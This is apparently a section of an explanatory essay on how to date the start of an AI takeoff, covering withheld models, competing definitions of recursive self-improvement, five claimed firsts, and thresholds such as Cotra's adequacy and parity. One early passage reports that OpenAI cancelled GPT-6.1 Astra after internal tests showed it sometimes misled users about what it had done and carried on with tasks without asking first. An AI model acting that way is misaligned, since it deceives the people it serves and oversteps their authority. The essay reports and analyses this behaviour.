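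General release matters more to anyone who measures takeoff by the economy, as Hanson and Christiano do, because most businesses can't use a model until they can buy it. Even then, the effects take time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that an intelligence explosion inside the labs could take far longer to change daily life, since companies have to reorganise their work and employees have to decide when to trust the systems. OpenAI claims, on a page advertising Astra to businesses, that the model spares them much of this reorganisation.

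A release also lets the public try a model, which is probably how many people learn what AI can do. But people can hear about a model earlier. Altman was demonstrating Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington in late July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*, and the mathematical proofs were public a month before the launch. Anthropic published a detailed account of Mythos without offering it for general sale, while Tegmark's Omegas disclose nothing. How early the public finds out therefore depends partly on what companies choose to disclose.

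### A model that never reached customers

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the plan, as Mediafax reported in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The new model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs by itself. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes continued with a task when it should have asked first.

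GPT-6.1 may still affect later models. OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, in which a system learns from a very large amount of data. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. If GPT-6.1's faults come from this later training, OpenAI could keep the base model and redo the rest. OpenAI is also investigating what went wrong, and its findings could change how it trains later models.

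This is still only a plan, and the feedback would be weaker than the kind Good described, because GPT-6.1 would supply material for its successors without designing them. But it shows that a system can influence later ones even if no customer ever uses it.

An earlier case of a company keeping a strong model to itself came in the summer of 2025, when an OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone* reports OpenAI as saying that the model belonged to an internal research track and that GPT-5, its next public model, would not have the same mathematical ability. Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress by its products that summer would have underestimated it, at least in mathematics.

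### What researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Seven participants came from a search of the literature on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight from relevant conference workshops, and ten from professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

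Seventeen participants described a similar path to automated AI research, which the study divides into three stages:

1. AI tools make researchers faster, but the need for human oversight limits the gain.
2. AI carries out parts of a research project by itself while people set the direction.
3. AI runs complete research cycles by itself.

One participant, a professor, expected people to then become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them. None of the three stages starts with a product launch. Before the interviewer had raised the subject, two participants suggested that a company's decision to keep its models internal, the opposite of a launch, would be a milestone.

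The study gives two figures for how many participants expected companies to keep such models internal. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. In the detailed results, only 20 participants gave a clear answer about deployment. Ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected them to release the models, and six gave more nuanced answers, such as that it would vary by company. Adding all six to the ten gives only 16, so the two figures probably rest on different questions or different readings of the interviews. I would rely on the ten, because that figure comes with a full breakdown.

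The most common argument for secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors speed up too. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power, since chips serving customers can't run experiments. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling access would be a poor use of the chips. The need for money came up in ten interviews as an argument for release. A startup founder said that the labs have to show investors growing revenue, and that "holding a model back is expensive".

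In 2026, Anthropic said it held back Mythos because it was worried about attackers using it, a type of concern that came up in only six interviews. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 that year because of the model's behaviour. Neither company said it was trying to keep an advantage over competitors, although a company with that motive might not admit it. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra within weeks of its first known internal use, as the participants who stressed financial motives would have expected.

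Field and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents AI researchers in general. It was small and not random, and only about one in seven of the people they invited took part. People who write about self-improvement, or who are recommended by other participants, may also take the idea more seriously than most of their colleagues. Only one author identified the themes in the transcripts. Claude helped sort the participants into the categories behind the ten, four and six, and another reader might have sorted some of them differently. The arguments people gave are therefore more useful than the exact proportions.

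### A change in AI or a business decision?

Anyone can look up a system's release date. The developer usually publishes test results when it releases a system, and outsiders can then start running their own tests. So the release date is a convenient starting point for measuring how long a takeoff lasts.

But the release date depends heavily on decisions that have little to do with what the model can do. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause after the Hugging Face incident and extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". Without the delay, OpenAI could have released a model of roughly the same ability in August. A takeoff counted from Astra's release would then have started weeks earlier, although AI would have been no more advanced. Anthropic notes that its safety policy didn't require it to withhold Mythos, so that was a choice too. If a takeoff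 can start only with a general release, a company could delay the start indefinitely by not releasing its best models.

A delay of a few weeks between first internal use and release hardly matters for a takeoff that lasts ten years, but it matters for a much shorter one. Suppose a takeoff lasts three months from the first internal use of some model, and the model reaches customers after 42 days, which is how long Mythos took to reach its partners. Counting from the release would make the takeoff look about half as long as it was. The error would be larger if companies began to keep their models internal for longer.

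Because releases are so frequent, choosing which deployment counts also requires a capability threshold. But forecasters could then date the start of takeoff from when a model reaches that threshold, since waiting for a deployment only adds a delay.

First internal use is closer to the moment when a model can affect AI research, but it is harder for outsiders to observe. Anthropic gave the date for Mythos six weeks afterwards, and the public can only infer a latest possible date for Astra. The companies should have better records, because both now run checks before staff use such models widely. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI requires Astra models to pass alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, and then restricts their use for a time before making them more widely available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era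 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it is cautious because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

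## Does it start when AI first helps to improve AI?

Once a company's researchers can use a model, it can help them build the next one, even if the company never releases it. So one obvious way to date the start of a takeoff is from the first time AI helped to improve AI. Altman had something like this in mind when he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". But people mean very different things by recursive self-improvement, so they disagree about whether it has begun.

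### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write in a note for METR that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but people disagree about which feedback counts. Some, including Musk and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, count any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use the term only for fully autonomous improvement, in which an AI develops its own successor.

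If any feedback counts, takeoff starts no later than it does under the other two definitions, because both require some feedback. Lambert's condition, that feedback makes growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic's, that an AI builds its own successor, could be met in either order. People and AI together might make growth faster than exponential while people still ran the research. Or an AI might work without any human help, but each improvement might be harder than the last, so that progress slowed.

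The same person may define recursive self-improvement in more than one way. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions published since 1965, including several by Clark. In Clark's "maximalist" version, an AI can design its own successor. In his "prosaic" version, the AI labs see "a compounding speedup" in their productivity, which could start years earlier.

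An older meaning of "recursive self-improvement" is narrower still. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues that Yudkowsky, in 2008, meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Such an AI would have to understand its own workings, and current models have no special insight into theirs. When they help with AI research, they do much the same work as human researchers, such as curating data and adjusting settings. On this reading, AI could take over all AI research without any recursive self-improvement. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI substantially, but he is less sure that it would produce the very fast takeoff Yudkowsky expected. In an online discussion, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a participant objected that the difference is one of degree and asked how little human involvement there must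 be for the term to apply.

A simple test for the cases that people have called firsts is whether AI's improvement to AI also made the next improvement easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain" as what happens when a system helps to produce a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement then requires such gains to continue from one system to the next.

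### Five claimed firsts

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (14 May 2025) announced a system in which Gemini models write variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the models build on the best. The system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini depends on, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models had therefore helped speed up the training of their own successors.

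People had a large part in this. A programmer starts AlphaEvolve by supplying instructions, an initial program and the evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, told VentureBeat that the team tries to pick the pieces where a speed-up would have the most impact.

AlphaEvolve made the operation 23% faster and cut training time by 1%, so the operation originally took up only about 5% of that time. Even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that 5%. The saving in staff time may matter more, since this kind of optimisation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

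AlphaEvolve may have begun helping to improve AI before it was announced in May 2025. By then, Google had been using another of its discoveries, a rule for scheduling jobs in data centres, for over a year. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. If some of that went to AI research, AlphaEvolve was already helping to improve AI by the spring of 2024.

Also in May 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) described a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent consists of an existing language model and a program that lets the model run commands and change files. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes that feature into the program. The new version then takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of agents that can be chosen for further changes.

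After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on another coding test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a step that made several attempts and chose the best. People had picked the tests and written the procedure for selecting agents. The system couldn't change that procedure or the underlying language model.

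Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improved agents were better at making further improvements. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This comparison is the most direct evidence of recursive gain in any of the five cases, because it isolates the effect of letting better agents make the changes. A single run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would keep improving.

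OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026) describes the model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to find faults in the training run, analyse test results and manage the model's deployment. OpenAI reported a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but gave no measurement.

Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines such as "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since other software companies use AI for similar jobs. That correction is fair, but similar jobs can have different effects. An AI that fixes a fault in its own training run might become better at fixing bugs, which wouldn't happen if it fixed a bug in a payroll system.

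In March 2026 Karpathy let an AI agent run experiments on a small language model for two days, as Fortune (2026) reported. VentureBeat describes the loop, which he called autoresearch. The agent changes the training program, trains the model for a few minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the predictions improve and undoes it otherwise. About 20 of roughly 700 changes helped. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they cut the training time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

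Karpathy designed the loop and chose the measure of success. The agent was improving a different and much weaker model, so its discoveries didn't make it a better researcher. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that some gains from one session also failed to carry over to the next, and quotes Karpathy as saying "These things are fragile". An AI company could use an agent's discoveries to improve its successor by running the same process on the training code for its next agent, but Karpathy's experiment didn't do that.

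The fifth claim is about AI's share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines that reach production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. People still choose the goals and direct and review Claude's work.

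The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote at least 80% of it, the rest could still amount to 1.6 times the 2024 total. That remainder includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's work that the tracking missed, so engineers probably weren't typing more than before. But the share could have risen to 80% simply because Claude added a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that AI's growing role doesn't by itself demonstrate a lasting process in which each improvement adds to the capacity for the next.

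A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model is more informative. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. But the later model clearly does much better on the same task. This improvement is recursive gain only if earlier Claude models helped to produce it. They probably did, but so did Anthropic's researchers and their computers, and the test can't separate these contributions.

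| Case | What the AI changed | What people did | Measured gain | Did it make the next round easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (May 2025) | One operation used in Gemini | Chose the target and supplied the evaluator | 1% less training time | Slightly, mostly by saving staff time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025) | Its own tools and working methods | Chose the tests, the language model and the selection procedure | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Yes, within an 80-round run |
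| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Parts of its own training and deployment | Set the tasks and used the results | None published | Plausibly, but OpenAI gave no measurement |
| Karpathy's autoresearch (March 2026) | The training program of a small model | Designed the loop and chose the measure | 11% less training time | No, the agent was improving a different model |
| Claude at Anthropic (May 2026) | Over 80% of merged code | Chose goals, directed and reviewed | Eight times as much code per engineer, which overstates productivity | Probably, by an unknown amount |

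### Didn't compilers do this first?

Crowcroft's comparison with compilers is a problem for anyone who thinks any feedback is enough to start a takeoff. Engineers likewise design new chips with software that runs on older ones, so by that standard the start keeps moving earlier. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loosest definition could apply to "almost any technology since the dawn of humanity".

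Restricting the definition to AI doesn't help much. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) already described scientists building better AI with steadily improving software tools. He classed this as "indirect" recursive improvement, although he hesitated to call it self-improvement while the scientists themselves stayed the same. If this indirect improvement counts as the start, the announcements of May 2025 came at least ten years after it.

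One reply is that the new systems can do a much broader range of tasks. A compiler performs one step of the work, whereas a language model can write a program, run an experiment with it and help to interpret the result. Breadth matters because if a tool speeds up only one step, the other steps still limit the overall pace.

Requiring breadth separates Claude and GPT-5.3-Codex from a compiler, but it doesn't work nearly as well for AlphaEvolve, which needs a goal that a program can score. AlphaEvolve sped up some low-level instructions for AI chips by as much as 32.5%, in an area that compilers usually optimise heavily already. That is impressive, but it is still the kind of work a compiler does. A breadth requirement would therefore weaken the case for AlphaEvolve, which has a measured effect on a leading model, and favour GPT-5.3-Codex, which has none. Models also become broader gradually,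 so the requirement still doesn't give a first date.

The other reply is that the new improvements compound. Yampolskiy gives an example of an improvement that doesn't, in which an optimising compiler is applied to its own source code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The compiler would end up about 24% more efficient, but it would still apply the same optimisations. Recursive self-improvement, as Yampolskiy defines it, requires a system that gets "better at getting better".

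The Darwin Gödel Machine did better than this compiler, at least for 80 rounds, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it leaves out the people who use compilers. A compiler working alone soon runs out of improvements, but people in the computing industry kept inventing new optimisations and designing new chips, and each generation of tools helped them make the next. A company whose researchers use Claude should be compared with an industry whose engineers use compilers, and progress compounds in both.

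The company's speed of improvement could set it apart. The best evidence for this is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI. The reply about compounding is therefore reasonable for late 2026, but it doesn't justify using any of the five events as a starting date. Of the five announcements, only Anthropic's came with evidence that AI progress as a whole had sped up. The length of the tasks that models can complete was doubling about every four months instead of every seven. But Anthropic acknowledged that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

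### Improvement towards a fixed target

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and distinguishes two kinds of improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system gets better as measured by a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process that produces the improvements. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. The system that came closest to open-ended self-improvement ran the later stages of another model's training for several weeks without human involvement, though people had set the objective.

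This seems to be because a system needs a reliable way to tell whether a change has helped. Chen and colleagues rank the signals a system can use for this, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that systems with stronger signals improve more. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found a similar pattern in 45 self-improving systems. About 69% of them worked towards a target that a machine could check, and the procedure for making improvements was almost always a fixed program. Exceptions include Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

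All five claimed first cases were bounded in this sense. AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Karpathy's agent were each built to raise a score that people had chosen, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic decided what counted as an improvement. If a takeoff requires open-ended improvement, it didn't start with any of them.

The survey is weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies, which publish only some of their work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this hides the most advanced part of the field. They also relied on one person to correct the automatic sorting of papers. Finally, 74% of the papers date from 2026, so it is too early to judge the value of most of them.

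Bounded improvement can still be fast. Chen and colleagues note that the theoretical limits on self-improvement don't restrict what bounded systems can achieve when people direct them. When a system reaches one target, its developers can give it a harder one. AI research could speed up this way for years without any system choosing its own goals.

### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but doubts that this will lead to a takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, he argues that recursive self-improvement rests on three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to undermine all three.

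The first source of friction is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. A model that scores better also isn't always more useful. Lambert remembers the excitement over AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of AI models, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can use 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Handing the supervision to AI wouldn't entirely solve this, because copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. Company leaders also have to ration computing power, and he thinks they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone.

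Anthropic's experience supports him on the second point. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and the staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had Claude models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were rated better only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement seems to be improving, but they are still much more useful for catching mistakes than for replacing a good researcher.

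In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This is the kind of loss Lambert has in mind, where success on a narrow measure doesn't fully carry over to the systems that matter.

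Lambert agrees that models are already "performing self-improvement", so this friction doesn't change the starting date for someone who counts any feedback. He expects the friction to make later progress look, in hindsight, more like a straight line than an exponential. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't refute him, because he predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step and warned that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. If progress kept speeding up as companies added more agents, that would count against him.

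## Does it start when an AI first builds another AI?

In all the cases so far, people were still directing the research. Someone who thinks that is too weak to count as a takeoff might wait for the first AI that another AI has built. But people use that description for very different achievements:

- an agent writes the instructions and tools of another agent, while the language model inside stays the same;
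- an agent trains a small model;
- an AI system designs and trains a successor to the most advanced models, with no human involved.

AI agents were designing other agents by 2024 and training small models by 2025. By late 2026, no company had announced that an AI had built a leading model by itself.

### Agents that design agents

Developers usually call the code that controls an agent's language model the harness. It determines what the model sees at each step, which tools it can use, what it keeps when a conversation grows long, and when a task is finished. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) points out that changing only the harness can greatly affect how well a model performs.

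Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave the job of designing agents to a language model, which they called the meta agent. It repeats four steps:

1. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores.
2. It describes an idea for a new agent, writes the agent as a program and checks twice that the idea is new.
3. The new agent attempts some test problems. If the program has errors, the meta agent tries to fix them, up to five times.
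4. The new agent and its score go into the archive.

In one experiment, the agents had to solve small grid puzzles from ARC, a test of working out a rule from a few examples. The archive started with five designs by human researchers, and within 25 rounds the meta agent had produced better ones. The best used an elaborate feedback system that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, which hadn't scored well at first. Agents that the meta agent designed for one set of maths problems also beat the human designs on two other sets, by 25.9% and 13.2%.

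People still did a lot of the work. Hu and colleagues chose the problems and the scoring, and supplied a basic program so that the meta agent only had to write one function. The meta agent ran on GPT-4, while the agents it designed ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 to save money. None of the new agents took over designing agents, so there was no feedback from one generation to the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine added that feedback a year later by having agents edit their own code.

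*Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a more recent system of this kind. A coding agent can read the code of every earlier harness and the records of its runs, and it decides which to build on. The developers left these decisions to the agent so that the system would improve automatically as coding agents got better. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) proposes a second loop, which improves the procedure for improving harnesses. But in most such systems, the agent that proposes the changes still runs on a fixed harness that people designed. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), people also design most harnesses in current use.

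In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of improvement "Harness RSI", although the model's parameters never change. A fixed model probably limits how far the improvement can go. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examines whether a better harness lets a model do new things or only draws out what it could already do, by comparing old and new harnesses over repeated attempts at the same tasks.

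Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten with the old harness and eight out of ten with the new one. Given ten attempts with the old harness, it would still succeed at least once about 65% of the time, so the new harness made the model more reliable at something it could already do. If the model never succeeds with the old harness, however many attempts it gets, the new one has probably added an ability. Greater reliability is useful, but these gains end once the model reliably does everything it can.

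### Agents that train models

Training changes the model itself, so it is closer to what most people would call building an AI. Claude and Karpathy's agent have both worked on training small models, but those models were far too weak to train other models.

Mistakes are also much cheaper with small models. An agent can train a small model hundreds of times and keep whatever works, but nobody can afford to repeat a frontier training run that often. Anthropic spent about $18,000 on computing for the whole project in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

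Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tentatively estimated in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) that by March 2026, AI had a 50% success rate on some software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The tasks needed no new ideas, and the AI could check its work easily and cheaply, so it could keep correcting its mistakes. Most research at AI companies instead requires expensive experiments or good judgement about which ones to run.

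Greenblatt also ran his own trials. On two large software projects, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On an AI research task, to improve something already well optimised, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days or a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and weren't very good at finding ideas or choosing between them. The research task was also easy and cheap to check, so the cost of experiments can't explain the whole difference. The trials were informal, and he has kept the exact tasks private.

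### A successor built without people

Clark calls the most demanding version "no-human-involved AI R&D". The definition Cunningham quotes requires an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Favaro and Clark likewise define recursive self-improvement by what an AI can do. A company might have such a system for months before letting it build a successor, or might always keep people involved as a precaution. If a takeoff starts when an AI gains this ability, it could therefore begin well before any AI uses it.

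In June 2026 Favaro and Clark wrote, "We are not there yet." By their account, Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much worse than people at choosing what to work on.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed a way to describe the stages between AI that helps researchers and AI that doesn't need them. In an April 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much output a field would lose if all its people stopped working, and how much it would lose without its machines. Farming would lose everything without people, because tractors and harvesters can't run a farm alone. It would probably also lose well over 90% of its output if farmers had to go back to medieval tools. The losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

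Cotra defines three thresholds:

- Adequacy is the first time that removing the people costs less than 100% of output, so the machines can make some progress alone, however slowly.
- Parity is the first time that removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first time that removing the people would increase output. Chess is already past this point, since a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

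The table follows an imaginary AI company as its AIs improve. Without AI, the company's researchers would make 50 points of progress a year.

| Stage | People and AIs together | AIs alone | People alone | Loss without people | Loss without AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Adequacy | 125 | 1 | 50 | 99% | 60% |
| Parity | 200 | 60 | 50 | 70% | 75% |
| Near-full automation | 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 20% | 95% |
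| Supremacy | 2,000 | 2,100 | 50 | None (5% gain) | 97.5% |

Both losses are measured from the same total, so the company reaches parity when the AIs alone would make more progress than the people alone. A company at parity can still need its people, and the one in this example would lose 70% of its progress if they left.

Before setting out these thresholds, Cotra had defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point where firing all technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%. She describes this as somewhat beyond parity. In the example it is far beyond parity, because the AIs' own output has to rise from 60 points to at least 750. The gap would be smaller if people and AIs depended less on each other.

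Parity also depends on what "removing the AIs" means. Greenblatt defines this more precisely by asking whether a company would do better to fire everyone working in the field or to go back to the AI of 2020. For AI research, he counts everyone at the leading company who can program or has done machine learning research. Managers who can't program could stay, so even a company that could do without its researchers might not have an AI that works without humans.

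Cotra applies the thresholds to two fields, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories and power plants. An AI that could build its successor without human researchers would still need people to make its chips until AI production also reached adequacy.

In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy and would reach it within a couple of years. She thought parity could come a couple of years later, and that supremacy would follow within a year of parity. Greenblatt gives her median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production.

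She expects supremacy to follow parity so quickly because AI companies would by then effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. If Lambert is right that adding agents brings diminishing returns, the move from parity to supremacy could take much longer than a year.

### Why adequacy could pass unnoticed

Cotra points out that nobody would hand AI research over to AIs that could only just manage it. At adequacy, the imaginary company would normally make 125 points of progress a year, and its AIs alone would make 1. If the company sent its researchers home for six months to test the AIs, it would make half a point of progress instead of 62.5. Half a point is about a day and a half of normal progress, which would be too small to distinguish from none.

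Her own guess in April was that AI agents working without people would get badly stuck and research would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance AI research a little over several years. She wrote that she wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that AI had already reached adequacy.

A company could run a smaller test by giving a group of agents a small share of its computers and letting them work without human help. The agents might still rely on software and data that the company's staff maintain. The test would also have to last long enough for the agents to run into problems they couldn't solve.

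A similar problem could arise later, when AI does most of the work. In a January 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra discusses AI that could keep itself running and make copies of itself if every human died. She expects a period when people still do a few jobs and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. Outsiders would know even less. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, notes that evidence about such automation depends on what companies volunteer to release.

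### Coders, researchers and remote workers

Other authors set their thresholds by the jobs that AI can do. The AI Futures Project says a company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is like parity, but it covers only one part of AI research, so an AI could pass the test while people still chose every experiment.

The group's next threshold is a superhuman AI researcher. In *AI 2027*, this meant an AI that can do the best human researcher's job, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. A December 2025 version of the definition requires it to be 30 times faster and to have 30 times as many agents.

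Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study the possibility of an intelligence explosion, use the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a company advancing the state of the art. If the AI could do this at a reasonable cost, the company would lose little by replacing those workers, so the AI would be well past parity.

In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a stricter definition of ASARA, under which it can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is roughly the thinking capacity of 900,000 people. Eth and Davidson's definition doesn't specify a speed or number of copies. It is much easier to argue that ASARA would cause an explosion under the stricter definition, but AI that meets it is also likely to arrive later.

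| Threshold | What it requires | Can people still be necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AIs | Yes |
| Parity in AI research (Cotra) | Removing the AIs would slow research more than removing the people | Yes |
| Full automation (Cotra) | Firing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25% | Managers and workers outside the company can be |
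| Full automation (Greenblatt) | Firing the people who do AI research would slow progress by about 5% | Managers and workers outside the company can be |
| ASARA (Eth and Davidson) | AI can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company | Yes, for physical work |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project, December 2025) | AI does the best researcher's job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents | Yes, outside research |
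| No-human-involved AI R&D (Clark) | AI could plausibly build its own successor | Not in AI research |

The thresholds don't have to be reached in the order shown. An AI that barely meets Clark's definition might take ten years to build a slightly better successor, in which case AI research would be past adequacy but far from parity. AI research could also reach parity while people still did one small but essential job, so that no AI could build a successor alone.

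### How close AI had come by November 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The levels that matter most here are AL3, "collaborates", and AL4, "leads". As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction and a person supervises.

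Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. None of the work had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, an AI could find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Anthropic's models were therefore rating their own share of the company's work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements, which should help.

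The jump from under 1% to 26% also exaggerates how much Claude improved. Most of the work was at AL3 or above by August, so many tasks may have been just below AL4, and a modest improvement could have raised a lot of them to AL4 at once.

The index also can't show whether Anthropic's research has reached adequacy, because it records how staff and Claude share the work. Much of the work on AL4 tasks might continue without its supervisors if they hardly ever have to step in, but all of it might soon stop if every task needs one correction a week.

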